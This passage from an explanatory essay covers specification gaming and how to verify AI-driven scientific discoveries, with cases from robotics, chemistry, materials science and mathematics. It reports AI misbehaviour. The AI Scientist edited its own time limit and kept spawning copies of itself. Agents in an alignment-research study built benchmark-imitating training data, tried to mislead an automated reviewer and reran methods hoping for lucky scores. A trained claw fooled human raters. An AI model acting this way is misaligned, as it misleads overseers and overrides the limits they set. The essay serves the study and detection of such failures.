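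A recent tennis robot passed a harder version of this test. Huxiu's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026) describes LATENT, a system from Tsinghua University, the robotics company Galbot and others. LATENT used reinforcement learning in a simulator to combine and correct fragments of human tennis movements. It then controlled a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which kept up rallies with people. At the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a Galbot robot using this approach played three rallies of more than 20 exchanges each.

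LATENT's developers changed the conditions during training as well, varying the ball's air resistance and its coefficient of restitution, which is its speed after a bounce divided by its speed before. The coefficient ranged from 0.71 to 0.79. Rebound height is the drop height times the square of the coefficient, so a ball dropped from one metre would rebound to between 50 and 62 centimetres. A swing that relied on one exact bounce would often miss in training, so the search would be unlikely to keep it.

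Other projects vary the scene instead. Adrien (2026), in *Ce robot a appris dans 150 000 mondes virtuels*, reports on a humanoid that practised walking to an object and grasping it in more than 150,000 virtual scenes before doing so in the real world. Varying the scenes makes transfer more likely, but as the surfing seekers showed, it can't remove an exploit that relies on something every scene shares.

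Success on hardware is strong evidence that a strategy doesn't depend on a simulator bug. Failure is harder to interpret. A policy that doesn't exploit a bug can still fail because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. Running the policy in simulation with a more slippery floor can test this explanation. If it fails there too, the problem is probably a narrow skill rather than an exploit.

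Testing on hardware also can't reveal an exploit of the hardware itself. The evolved radio would have gotten the same score again on the same bench, and the tokamak controller worked on the real machine despite the strain it caused.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

Some real discoveries work only in a narrow setting. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a form of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player quoted by Dharna and colleagues, human players usually rely on armies as Germany, but Diplodocus built fleets to attack Scandinavia and left its border with France weak. Most French players thought a naval Germany was no threat to them, so they did not attack.

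The strategy could collapse against a French player who knew the plan. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players would get better results on average by copying it, but he won't play the full version because it could lose him a game he would otherwise do well in.

Like the ring attack, this strategy depends on an opponent's mistake. But Diplodocus was supposed to do well against human players, and many of them underestimate a naval Germany. Playing the strategy against another experienced human is a fair test of that goal, while playing it against a French player who already knows the plan is a stricter test than the goal requires. If people learn to counter the strategy, it will lose its value, but it will still have been a discovery about how people played at the time.

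An exploit can also survive every change a judge thinks to try. The StarCraft agents that handed control to the built-in AI might well have kept winning on new maps and against new enemies, because the built-in AI can play there too. The test would have exposed the exploit only if someone had changed what happened at the boundary, and that idea came from looking at the agents' behaviour. Changing the conditions therefore works best when combined with tracing how an agent earns its score.

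Patching one exploit can also make another possible. The first hide-and-seek arena had no edges, and hiders won every game by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the arena, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the enclosing wall and out of the seekers' reach.

Suppose a task has ten gaps and a judge's set of changes can expose eight of them. Once the developers have closed those eight, any exploit the search still finds must use one of the other two, and it will pass every test in the set. A pass is then weaker evidence of a genuine discovery than it was at the start, even though the task has improved. Keeping some changes back until the developers have finished patching helps, as with held-out tests.

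It also helps to let a program look for changes people would not think of. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one called MADRID, which searches for game settings in which a trained agent fails. Unlike the attack on KataGo, it doesn't need to train an adversary, so it is practical for a judge to rerun it after each patch.

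## Confirming a scientific result outside the system that found it

Making and testing a new drug or crystal takes much longer than replaying a game under changed rules, which a program can do in minutes. A scientific search therefore usually scores its candidates with a stand-in for the measurement, such as a simulator, a model trained on past measurements, or a fixed dataset. These stand-ins are most reliable near the cases their makers had in mind, and a search for high scores tends to move away from those cases, as the Doom agent did when it learned to put out imaginary fireballs.

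Physical measurement is the strongest independent check, because a molecule's behaviour in a test tube doesn't depend on the errors in anyone's model of it. Krenn's simulator found real physics, but confirming the theory that followed took laboratory work. The model's errors can still affect the result if they influence which instrument people choose or how they interpret the reading.

### Molecules that score too well

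Researchers have tested many molecule-design programs on a score called penalized logP. LogP is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a substance's concentration in octanol, an oily liquid, to its concentration in water. It affects how drugs pass through cell membranes. The penalized version subtracts points for features such as being hard to synthesize. During a search, a program estimates the whole score from the molecule's structure.

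*Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) compared several molecule generators on this score. All produced molecules that scored far above anything in the dataset, but most had only learned to repeat one pattern many times. A very long chain of carbon atoms is enough to score highly.

A long carbon chain can get an estimated logP too high for any experiment to confirm. Suppose each extra carbon adds 0.4 to the estimate. A chain of 100 carbons then scores about 40, which means 10⁴⁰ molecules of the compound in octanol for every one in the same volume of water. A litre of octanol contains only about 4 × 10²⁴ molecules, so nobody could observe that ratio.

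The penalty for difficult synthesis didn't stop this kind of exploit either. In *Grammars and reinforcement learning for molecule optimization* (2018), the search added as many aromatic rings (flat rings like benzene) as it could, which raised logP but made the synthesis term very bad. It then attached many halogen atoms, which brought the synthesis term back up. The total score rose by an order of magnitude, but the molecules did not look like realistic candidates for any use. The researchers added a stronger penalty and a weak pull towards known molecules. This reduced the rings, but the best molecules still had many more halogens than usual.

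### Control models

A chemist can easily recognize a hundred-carbon chain as an exploit. Exploits are harder to spot when the designed molecules look plausible and the score comes from a model that predicts a property such as whether a molecule will block a particular protein. Renz and colleagues tested for such exploits with control models, which predict the same property but play no part in the search.

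Researchers can build a control by splitting the measurements in half and training a separate model on each half. The search changes molecules to raise one model's prediction, while the other model scores the same molecules without guiding the search. A molecule that has the property should score well on both. Renz and colleagues found that scores kept rising on the optimized model without a matching rise on the controls, so part of the gain came from quirks of the optimized model.

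In the earlier formula S = V + E, V is the molecule's real value and is the same for both models, but each model has its own error E. Suppose both predictions start at 0.3, and the search raises the optimized model's prediction to 0.9 and the control's to 0.5. Only a third of the apparent gain appears in the control's prediction.

A gap between the two models' scores doesn't always indicate an exploit. Each model was trained on only half the data, so their scores may differ for ordinary molecules too. A fair test compares the gap with the one for real, already measured molecules that score equally high on the optimized model. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both halves of the data come from the same laboratory tests. If neither half contains a molecule at all similar to the new one, both predictions may be unreliable and still agree.

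### The A-Lab

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Researchers gave it a list of crystals that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. Software trained on published recipes proposed how to make each one, and robot arms mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

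The A-Lab checked its samples with X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into peaks at particular angles, and the pattern depends on how its atoms are arranged. The lab's software compared the measured peaks with those calculated for the target material and estimated how much of the sample was the target. If the estimate was above 50%, the lab counted a success. Otherwise it tried another recipe, until it had none left. It tested 353 recipes in all. The diffraction analysis was therefore the evaluator in a search, and if it misidentified a sample as the target, the lab would stop work on that target and record a success.

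*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined all 43 A-Lab products, including two that needed human help, and concluded that none was new. Of the 36 that the A-Lab team classed as full successes, 35 had at least one of four faults.

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
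| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common fault is claiming an ordered arrangement of atoms that the data don't support. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and they mix in any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random. In the A-Lab's target, Mg₃NiO₄, the metals instead alternate regularly. This ordering would add a peak near 21.1 degrees to the diffraction pattern, but the measured pattern has no such peak.

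The size of the crystal's repeating unit also points to the random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide, and a random mixture falls between them in proportion to its nickel content. The A-Lab's product measured 4.2031, so the nickel share is

(4.214 − 4.2031) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26.

The recipe called for a quarter. A material that chemists have studied for years accounts for the whole result. Another claimed compound, made of tin, lead, antimony and oxygen, is probably related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. The ordered and disordered versions of this compound give almost identical X-ray patterns, so even a perfect fit to the diffraction data could not have established the new structure.

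The A-Lab measured real samples but still misidentified materials. Its software simulated each target's pattern from the Materials Project, the database that had proposed the target. That database describes every compound as perfectly ordered, so neither the prediction nor the identification accounted for disorder. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material should first try to explain the data with known ones, including leftover ingredients and mixtures, but the A-Lab mostly looked for confirmation that it had made its targets.

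Robert Palgrave, a chemist who later worked with Leeman on the critique, had raised early objections online. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had "no doubt" that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

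The journal published a correction in January 2026, as Dairaghi (2026) reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They now claim success on 36 of 57 targets.

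Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Under the corrected paper's criteria, either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target counts, so a known disordered compound can qualify. By that standard, the A-Lab is decent evidence that a robot can make many of the materials on a list. The corrected paper no longer includes the claim to have discovered dozens of materials. The original team did the reanalysis, although outside reviewers assessed it.

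### Thirty-four compounds from the databases

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable, melted each compound's ingredients together with an electric arc, and examined what formed. They counted a prediction as a full success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

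The databases score a compound by comparing its computed energy with the lowest energy that any mixture of other listed compounds could have with the same elements in the same proportions. A compound below that level should not break down into the others. The calculation assumes absolute zero and perfect order, and an unstable compound can look stable if nobody has computed the compounds it would break down into. Since each database lists on the order of 100,000 predicted stable compounds, a selection from the list will also include many such errors.

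Eight of the 34 targets formed the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition, but three of the eight had already been reported in the literature. The team counts three wholly new compounds: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Ten targets appeared to form disordered versions of the predicted structure, although the X-ray data could not rule out the ordered version for three of them. Most of the others broke up into several substances.

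A large energy margin did not guarantee that a compound would form. Both databases that list TiPt₅Ge rate it as more stable than TiPt₅Si, but only TiPt₅Si formed. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. Checking a second database is therefore an easy control, much like using a second molecule model, though all three databases share the assumptions about order and temperature.

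Success rates at other groups have varied widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted, all from a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. A failure doesn't prove that a compound is impossible to make, since a different method might produce it.

After the experiments, Di Gianluca and colleagues found that eleven targets shared a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy below that of their competitors in one of the databases, and a structure that would not distort spontaneously. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. Those three criteria are a promising filter, but the researchers chose and scored them using the same 34 results, so the filter still needs to be tested on other compounds.

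### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents can now carry out research from the idea to the written paper, so they can change the experiment itself as well as what it tests. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an early system of this kind from Sakana AI. When some of its experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In one case, according to Dharna and colleagues, it raised the limit from two hours to four.

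A result from a longer run can still be true, but comparing it with a rival method that had to finish in two hours is unfair. The remedy is to enforce the time limit in an outside process that the agent can't edit. The system had very little isolation of that sort, and in another run it kept starting copies of itself until a person had to intervene.

Ordinary mistakes can do as much damage as exploits. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that five of twelve ideas failed because of coding errors. Another experiment ran, but its code kept a parameter at 2 when it was supposed to compare the values 2, 3, 4 and 5, so any difference between the four results would have been noise. A replicator would have noticed the mistake by reimplementing the experiment from its written description, but not by rerunning the supplied code.

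### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a better-guarded task. They picked ten ways language models misbehave, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and built on whatever scored best.

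The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The researchers then took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero. An agent therefore can't do well by overfitting one benchmark and ignoring the rest. When the researchers let agents optimize a single benchmark, the gains did not generalize.

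Chen and colleagues tested in three ways whether the gains extended beyond the optimized measures. They first used another benchmark for each failure, which tested for the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The agents never saw these held-out benchmarks, and the operating system blocked access to them. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the held-out benchmark had the model use tools as an agent. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmarks for all ten failures.

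The researchers next tested the chosen methods with Petri, an auditing program in which one model invents new scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge then scores the worst behaviour. The methods improved on the original model for almost every type of failure and conversation length. The improvements persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

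The researchers used held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to try on Petri and the larger models. Because this made the held-out benchmark part of the selection, they treated Petri as the real test. In a further experiment, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to raise its Petri score. The model reached 65%, against 72% for the released model. Since the agent was optimizing for Petri, these figures are weaker evidence of behaviour outside it.

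This is good evidence that the improvements were more than benchmark tricks, but Petri's auditor and judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, a relative of the model that designed the methods, and related models may overlook the same things. The check on side effects was also lenient. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a general ability test was entirely below the original model's. Because the tests were small, a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points could pass.

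A search that has to avoid statistically significant losses can still cause real ones. With the agents' methods, scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the cases were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024.

### Data leakage

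Statistical evaluators, such as benchmark scores and significance tests, also have gaps that a search can exploit without changing the scoring code. One is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model or the person who built it. The compound that Szymanski and colleagues removed from the A-Lab paper is a simple example, because an algorithm that has already been given a compound may reproduce it from memory.

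Test questions that leak into a model's training data inflate its score in proportion to their number. If a model answers 60% of new questions correctly, and it remembers the answers to the 20% of test questions that were in its training data, it will score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68%. Removing exact copies helps but may leave near-copies, such as a training molecule that differs from a test molecule by one atom.

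A subtler leak occurs when someone uses all the data to decide what to measure. Suppose a researcher measures 10,000 genes in 20 patients, half of whom have a disease, and each gene is "high" or "low" in each patient at random. The chance that a given gene matches the diagnosis in at least 17 of the 20 patients is about 0.0013, so about 13 of the genes will do so by luck. If the researcher picks those genes first and then tests them on some of the same patients, they will report about 85% accuracy but be right only half the time on new patients. To avoid this, the researcher has to set the test patients aside before choosing the genes.

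Some agents in Chen and colleagues' study deliberately tried to create leakage. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and ten of those used training data built to imitate a benchmark's format. In eight, the agents tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

### Trying many analyses

In the other 26 or so cases, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such rerun reached the top three. People do something similar when they try many analyses and report the one that worked.

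The usual threshold for a statistical finding is the 5 percent level. If there is no real effect, a test at this level still reports one 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If there is no real effect, 150 independent tests at the 5% significance level have a more than 99.9% chance of producing at least one false positive. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the true figure is often lower, but a reader who sees only the successful analysis can't tell how many others there were.

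The standard correction for running many tests divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the overall chance of a false finding back to about 4.9%. The stricter threshold makes real but modest effects easier to miss. The correction also works only if the researcher counts every test, including the ones abandoned halfway. This is easier with AI agents, because software can record every run.

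The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, even when nobody cheats. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores have random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will look about 5 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison of AI agents with 28 human researchers. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, while the people submitted ideas they had no chance to refine. Scoring the winner again on fresh data removes this bias.

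The study also required each agent to write a short paper describing its method before seeing any result, and then froze the text. This stops an agent from inventing a reason afterwards for whatever happened to work. It doesn't identify which of 150 frozen papers deserves attention, so any report of the best score still has to include the number of attempts.

### How to replicate a surprising result

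The filter that Di Gianluca and colleagues found is a good example because it is plausible, useful and untested. A replication has a fixed prediction, a fresh sample, a different instrument and a separate team.

Before melting anything, the replicators write down which compounds they will try, which structure each should form, how pure the sample must be, and how many successes would support the filter. Suppose they choose ten compounds that pass the filter and require at least six to form. If the filter is useless and compounds form at the original overall rate of 8 in 34, the chance of six or more successes is about 1.5%. If the filter is as good as it looked, with 8 in 11 compounds forming, the chance is about 89%. Neither figure applies if the replicators change the threshold after seeing the results.

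The ten compounds must be a fresh sample, with none from the original 34 and preferably none that closely resemble them. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that the model behind their disorder estimates was trained on compounds that people had already made, and they recommend testing compositions that nobody has examined. The replicators should also search the literature before they begin, because the original team made three compounds before finding out that they were already known. For an AI system, a fresh sample means questions written after its training ended.

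Repeating an X-ray measurement reduces random error, but a different instrument can detect what X-rays miss. X-rays scatter from electrons, and iron and cobalt differ by only one electron. In two of the 34 samples, the peaks that would reveal how these metals are arranged could therefore have at most 0.04% of the strongest peak's intensity. Neutrons scatter from nuclei and distinguish the two metals easily. Leeman and colleagues also recommend measuring which elements a sample contains. The sample must be nearly pure, because measuring a mixture gives only its average composition. In studies of language models, the equivalent is a new benchmark with a judge model from an unrelated developer.

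Leeman and colleagues found the A-Lab's errors using only the published diffraction plots, which they had to convert back into numbers. Such reanalysis takes relatively little work and should come first, but it can't detect a contaminated sample or a badly aligned machine. In a full replication, a second team follows the written recipe with its own ingredients and equipment. It should also use its own analysis code, at least until the two groups have compared answers, because shared code would repeat any bug.

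If the second team fails to reproduce the result, it should have both teams' samples measured on the same instrument. If only the first team's samples have the claimed structure, the structure is real but the recipe is incomplete. If neither team's samples have it, the original identification was probably wrong.

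## Finding out whether the result is new

Replication can confirm that a result is true but not that it is new, because the answer may already be in a journal, another laboratory's unpublished files or the model's training data.

| Origin of the answer | What happened | What usually gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| New result | Nobody had the answer before | Thorough searches and specialists find nothing earlier |
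| Independent rediscovery | Someone had the answer, but the system did not draw on it | The earlier work appeared after training ended, or never became public |
| Retrieval | The model met the answer in training and reproduced it | The earlier work is older than the model and shares arbitrary details with the output |
| Copied answer | The system found the answer while working on the task | The log shows the system opening the source |

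Of these, only a copied answer is an exploit, and only when the task-setter wanted the system to work the answer out. In that case, the specification had a gap because it left the answer within reach. If a programmer just wants a bug fixed, an agent that looks up the official fix has done its job.

A rediscovered or recalled proof achieves the goal without exploiting any gap, but it is not a full discovery because somebody already knew it. Recall can still distort a benchmark, as when GPT-5.2 recalled the "edit_only" parameter.

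### A construction that was mostly in print

Arithmetic modulo a prime p has only p numbers, so a four-dimensional space over them has p⁴ points. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a whole line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of size

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + smaller terms.

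The first two coefficients match those of the best earlier construction, by Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao. Georgiev and colleagues compared the two sets and found that, after trivial changes of variable, they were identical outside a three-dimensional subspace and fairly similar inside it. That subspace contains 1/p of all the points, so for p = 1,009 the sets can differ on at most 0.1% of the space. AlphaEvolve's p² term may be slightly smaller, but for this p the whole term accounts for about five millionths of the set, and Bukh and Chao had not concentrated on the smaller terms.

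The team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper, which makes copying unlikely. Retrieval is harder to exclude, because the language model that writes AlphaEvolve's programs may have been trained on the paper. The resemblance doesn't prove retrieval, since good searches for the smallest set may converge on the same construction independently. Shared details that don't affect the score, such as the same odd choice of constant or the same misprint, would be better evidence.

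AlphaEvolve also looked for small Nikodym sets. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a promising set from complicated high-degree surfaces, but it was not optimal, and Google's reasoning system Deep Think had trouble analysing it. The mathematicians simplified the surfaces by hand, added some probabilistic ideas, and obtained a smaller set than any found before, which leaves out roughly 2.4p² ln p of the space's p³ points. The record is therefore a human result, although Georgiev and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve's construction with inspiring Tao's paper about it.

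### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most publicized result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of numbers, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method needs. But the count of 48 was not new. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a method based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, which form two pairs. Each pair needs one bracketed product, so the bracketed products take 32 multiplications. The products x₁x₂ depend only on the row of the left-hand matrix, and the products y₁y₂ only on the column of the right-hand one, so each group takes 8 multiplications and is reused for every entry. The total is 48, which Abraham Waksman reduced to 46 two years later.

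Winograd's identity relies on x₂y₂ = y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't rely on this, so a program can cut a large matrix into 16 blocks, apply the method to the blocks, and repeat. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calculates that the running time for n × n matrices then grows as n^2.792. The exponent is 2.807 for Strassen's method and about 2.37 for the best theoretical methods, which are completely impractical.

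Davis doubts that the method has much practical value, though he stresses that he is not an expert. The method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. Multiplying real matrices this way therefore takes between 50 and 144 real multiplications.

Whether the method is new depends on conditions that the headline left out. A method using 48 multiplications dates from 1968, but there was apparently no earlier one that worked for complex matrices without assuming that xy = yx. A judge should write out the claim with all its conditions before searching for earlier work, or the search may turn up a precedent for a different claim.

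### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed. When the site marks a problem "open", Bloom doesn't know of a solution, but one may already exist.

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney tried using ChatGPT to check the literature on one of these problems, and it pointed him to a paper with the answer. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that ten unsolved problems had been solved. Bloom objected that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about, and the executive deleted the post.

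Sawhney and Sellke had asked ChatGPT to search the literature, so it had not exploited anything. The false claim of discovery arose when someone described a search result as a solution. The searches were useful, because some of these proofs never mention Erdős and are hard for people to find. Google's Gemini, for example, found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper had already settled problem 1089.

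According to Scientific American, AI tools have since helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved. Most of that help was again literature search, but in many cases the models combined known theorems into new or improved solutions.

Problem 728 is a stronger case. Tao reports that AI solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. He says nobody had found the same result in the literature, only similar results with similar proofs. For most earlier AI solutions, he adds, someone later found an existing solution.

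Mathematicians now use finer categories than "solved by AI". They separate solutions the AI found in the literature from proofs it produced itself, and note whether anyone later found an earlier proof. They also distinguish existing solutions that the AI modified, joint work in which the AI supplied key steps, and papers by people who used AI only for code, calculations or references.

Because so many apparent solutions are later found in existing work, a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that a result is new. Suppose that 20 of 100 apparent solutions are new, and that a search finds existing solutions 80% of the time. It will miss 16 of the 80 old ones, so a result it doesn't find has a 20 in 36 chance of being new, or 56%. A second, equally reliable search with independent errors would leave about three old results and raise the chance to 86%.

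### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The team asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to look through 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked without human input for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports.

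One agent, reading the raw DNA sequence next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. The pattern resembles the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, but nobody yet knows what it does.

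Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave Claude only high-level direction. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues support this in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* with session transcripts and with signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude noticed the repeats in the data it was examining, but it doesn't rule out that something in its training made it more likely to look there.

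Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarizes his interview with the New York Times, reports that the team had published nothing but shared unpublished information with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

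He later told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. The company's documents give some support to Mestre's point about human direction. Bot Mutiny notes that, according to the technical report, nobody intervened in the search itself, but in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code."

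Both accounts of priority can be true, because ART may be new to the published literature but already known in Copenhagen, and perhaps elsewhere. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the most likely explanation is independent rediscovery of unpublished work. The model could instead have retrieved the result if the team's conversations reached its training data. Nobody has published evidence that the conversations did, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial.

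Dated files from Copenhagen could establish what the team knew and when. Someone could also give the same brief and database to another developer's model that the team had never used. If it flagged the same repeats, that would show that a model can find them without the team's conversations, though it wouldn't show how Claude found them.

### Tracing where an answer came from

A literature search should use the content of a result as well as its name. Mestre's team called the enzymes "jumbotrons", so a search for Anthropic's name would have missed their work even if they had published it. A biologist can search with the DNA sequence itself, and a mathematician with a formula. The best earlier bound for Kakeya sets in d dimensions has a second coefficient of

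(d + 1 − 2^(2−d)) / 2^(d−1).

For d = 4 this is 4.75/8, or 19/32, the same coefficient as in AlphaEvolve's set. The fraction is unusual enough that the match is a good reason to compare the two constructions point by point.

Specialists may know of work that searches can't find, including drafts, talks and results that nobody thought worth publishing. The judge should ask several of them, from different groups, before announcing anything. The question "Is this new?" invites a guess, so it is better to ask whether they have seen this object or something close to it.

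If earlier work turns up, the judge should compare its date with the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Work that first appeared after the cutoff can't have come from training. The comparison has to cover every model in the system and every round of training. It should also use the earliest public version of the work, because a preprint or a recorded talk can precede the journal article by years. A system with internet access could still have copied something newer, so the judge also needs the system's log of searches and opened files.

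The judge can also disguise the problem by removing names and changing the notation, then run it in a fresh session without internet access. If the model succeeds only when the problem carries its usual name, it is probably reproducing a memorized answer. Success on the disguised version is weaker evidence of originality, because a capable model may recognize the problem anyway. A variant with no published answer is a better test. Changing the dimension of the Kakeya problem would not produce one, since the earlier formula covers every dimension.

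Finally, the people who ran the search should record what they supplied. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for two-dimensional Nikodym sets over number systems with q elements, where q is the square of a prime. Without hints, its sets left out on the order of q ln q points. The team then told it that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, without revealing anything about the construction. AlphaEvolve improved immediately and eventually matched that figure. For q = 10,201, q ln q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about 1.03 million.

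The record should include failures too. In June 2025, Davis complained that DeepMind had published the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known result, but not the others, which numbered more than 37. He asked how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing power went into each group. Georgiev and colleagues later included problems on which AlphaEvolve had not succeeded, and reported that it always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt.

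In another run, they gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated Nikodym construction. After a few hundred iterations it succeeded, and it improved the construction slightly with tricks that happen to work for small primes. The evaluator measured only the size of the sets, so without a record of the prompt, someone could have mistaken the result for an independent rediscovery with a small new improvement.

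## Human review and how reviewers are misled

Most of the checks so far rely on a person, such as the specialist who recognizes an old construction or the physicist who knows which coils to leave alone. People know the purpose of a task and its unwritten constraints.

Reviewers sometimes need to know what a question is asking. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, set AI systems ten questions from their own mathematical research and kept the answers encrypted until the deadline eight days later. One version of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, interpreted "slice filtration" in the fifth question in an archaic sense. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers classified its answer as a misinterpretation and did not check the mathematics any further. The proof may have been correct under Aletheia's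 reading of the term.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) argues that mathematical review is moving towards judgments of this kind as software takes over proof checking. But most outputs don't come with a formal proof, so people still have to judge whether they are correct, and an optimizer can learn to exploit the reviewers' mistakes.

### The claw that seemed to grasp a ball

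In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgments instead of a written reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices and trained the robots to raise the predicted reward.

One robot was supposed to grasp a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on camera. The evaluators approved because the flat image gave them few clues to depth. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge distance.

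As with the flipped Lego brick, the robot learned what scored well, with no intent to deceive. A second camera angle would have been enough to expose the problem with the claw, but mistakes in a long argument or a complicated program are harder to find, however a reviewer examines them.

### Training that raised approval of wrong answers

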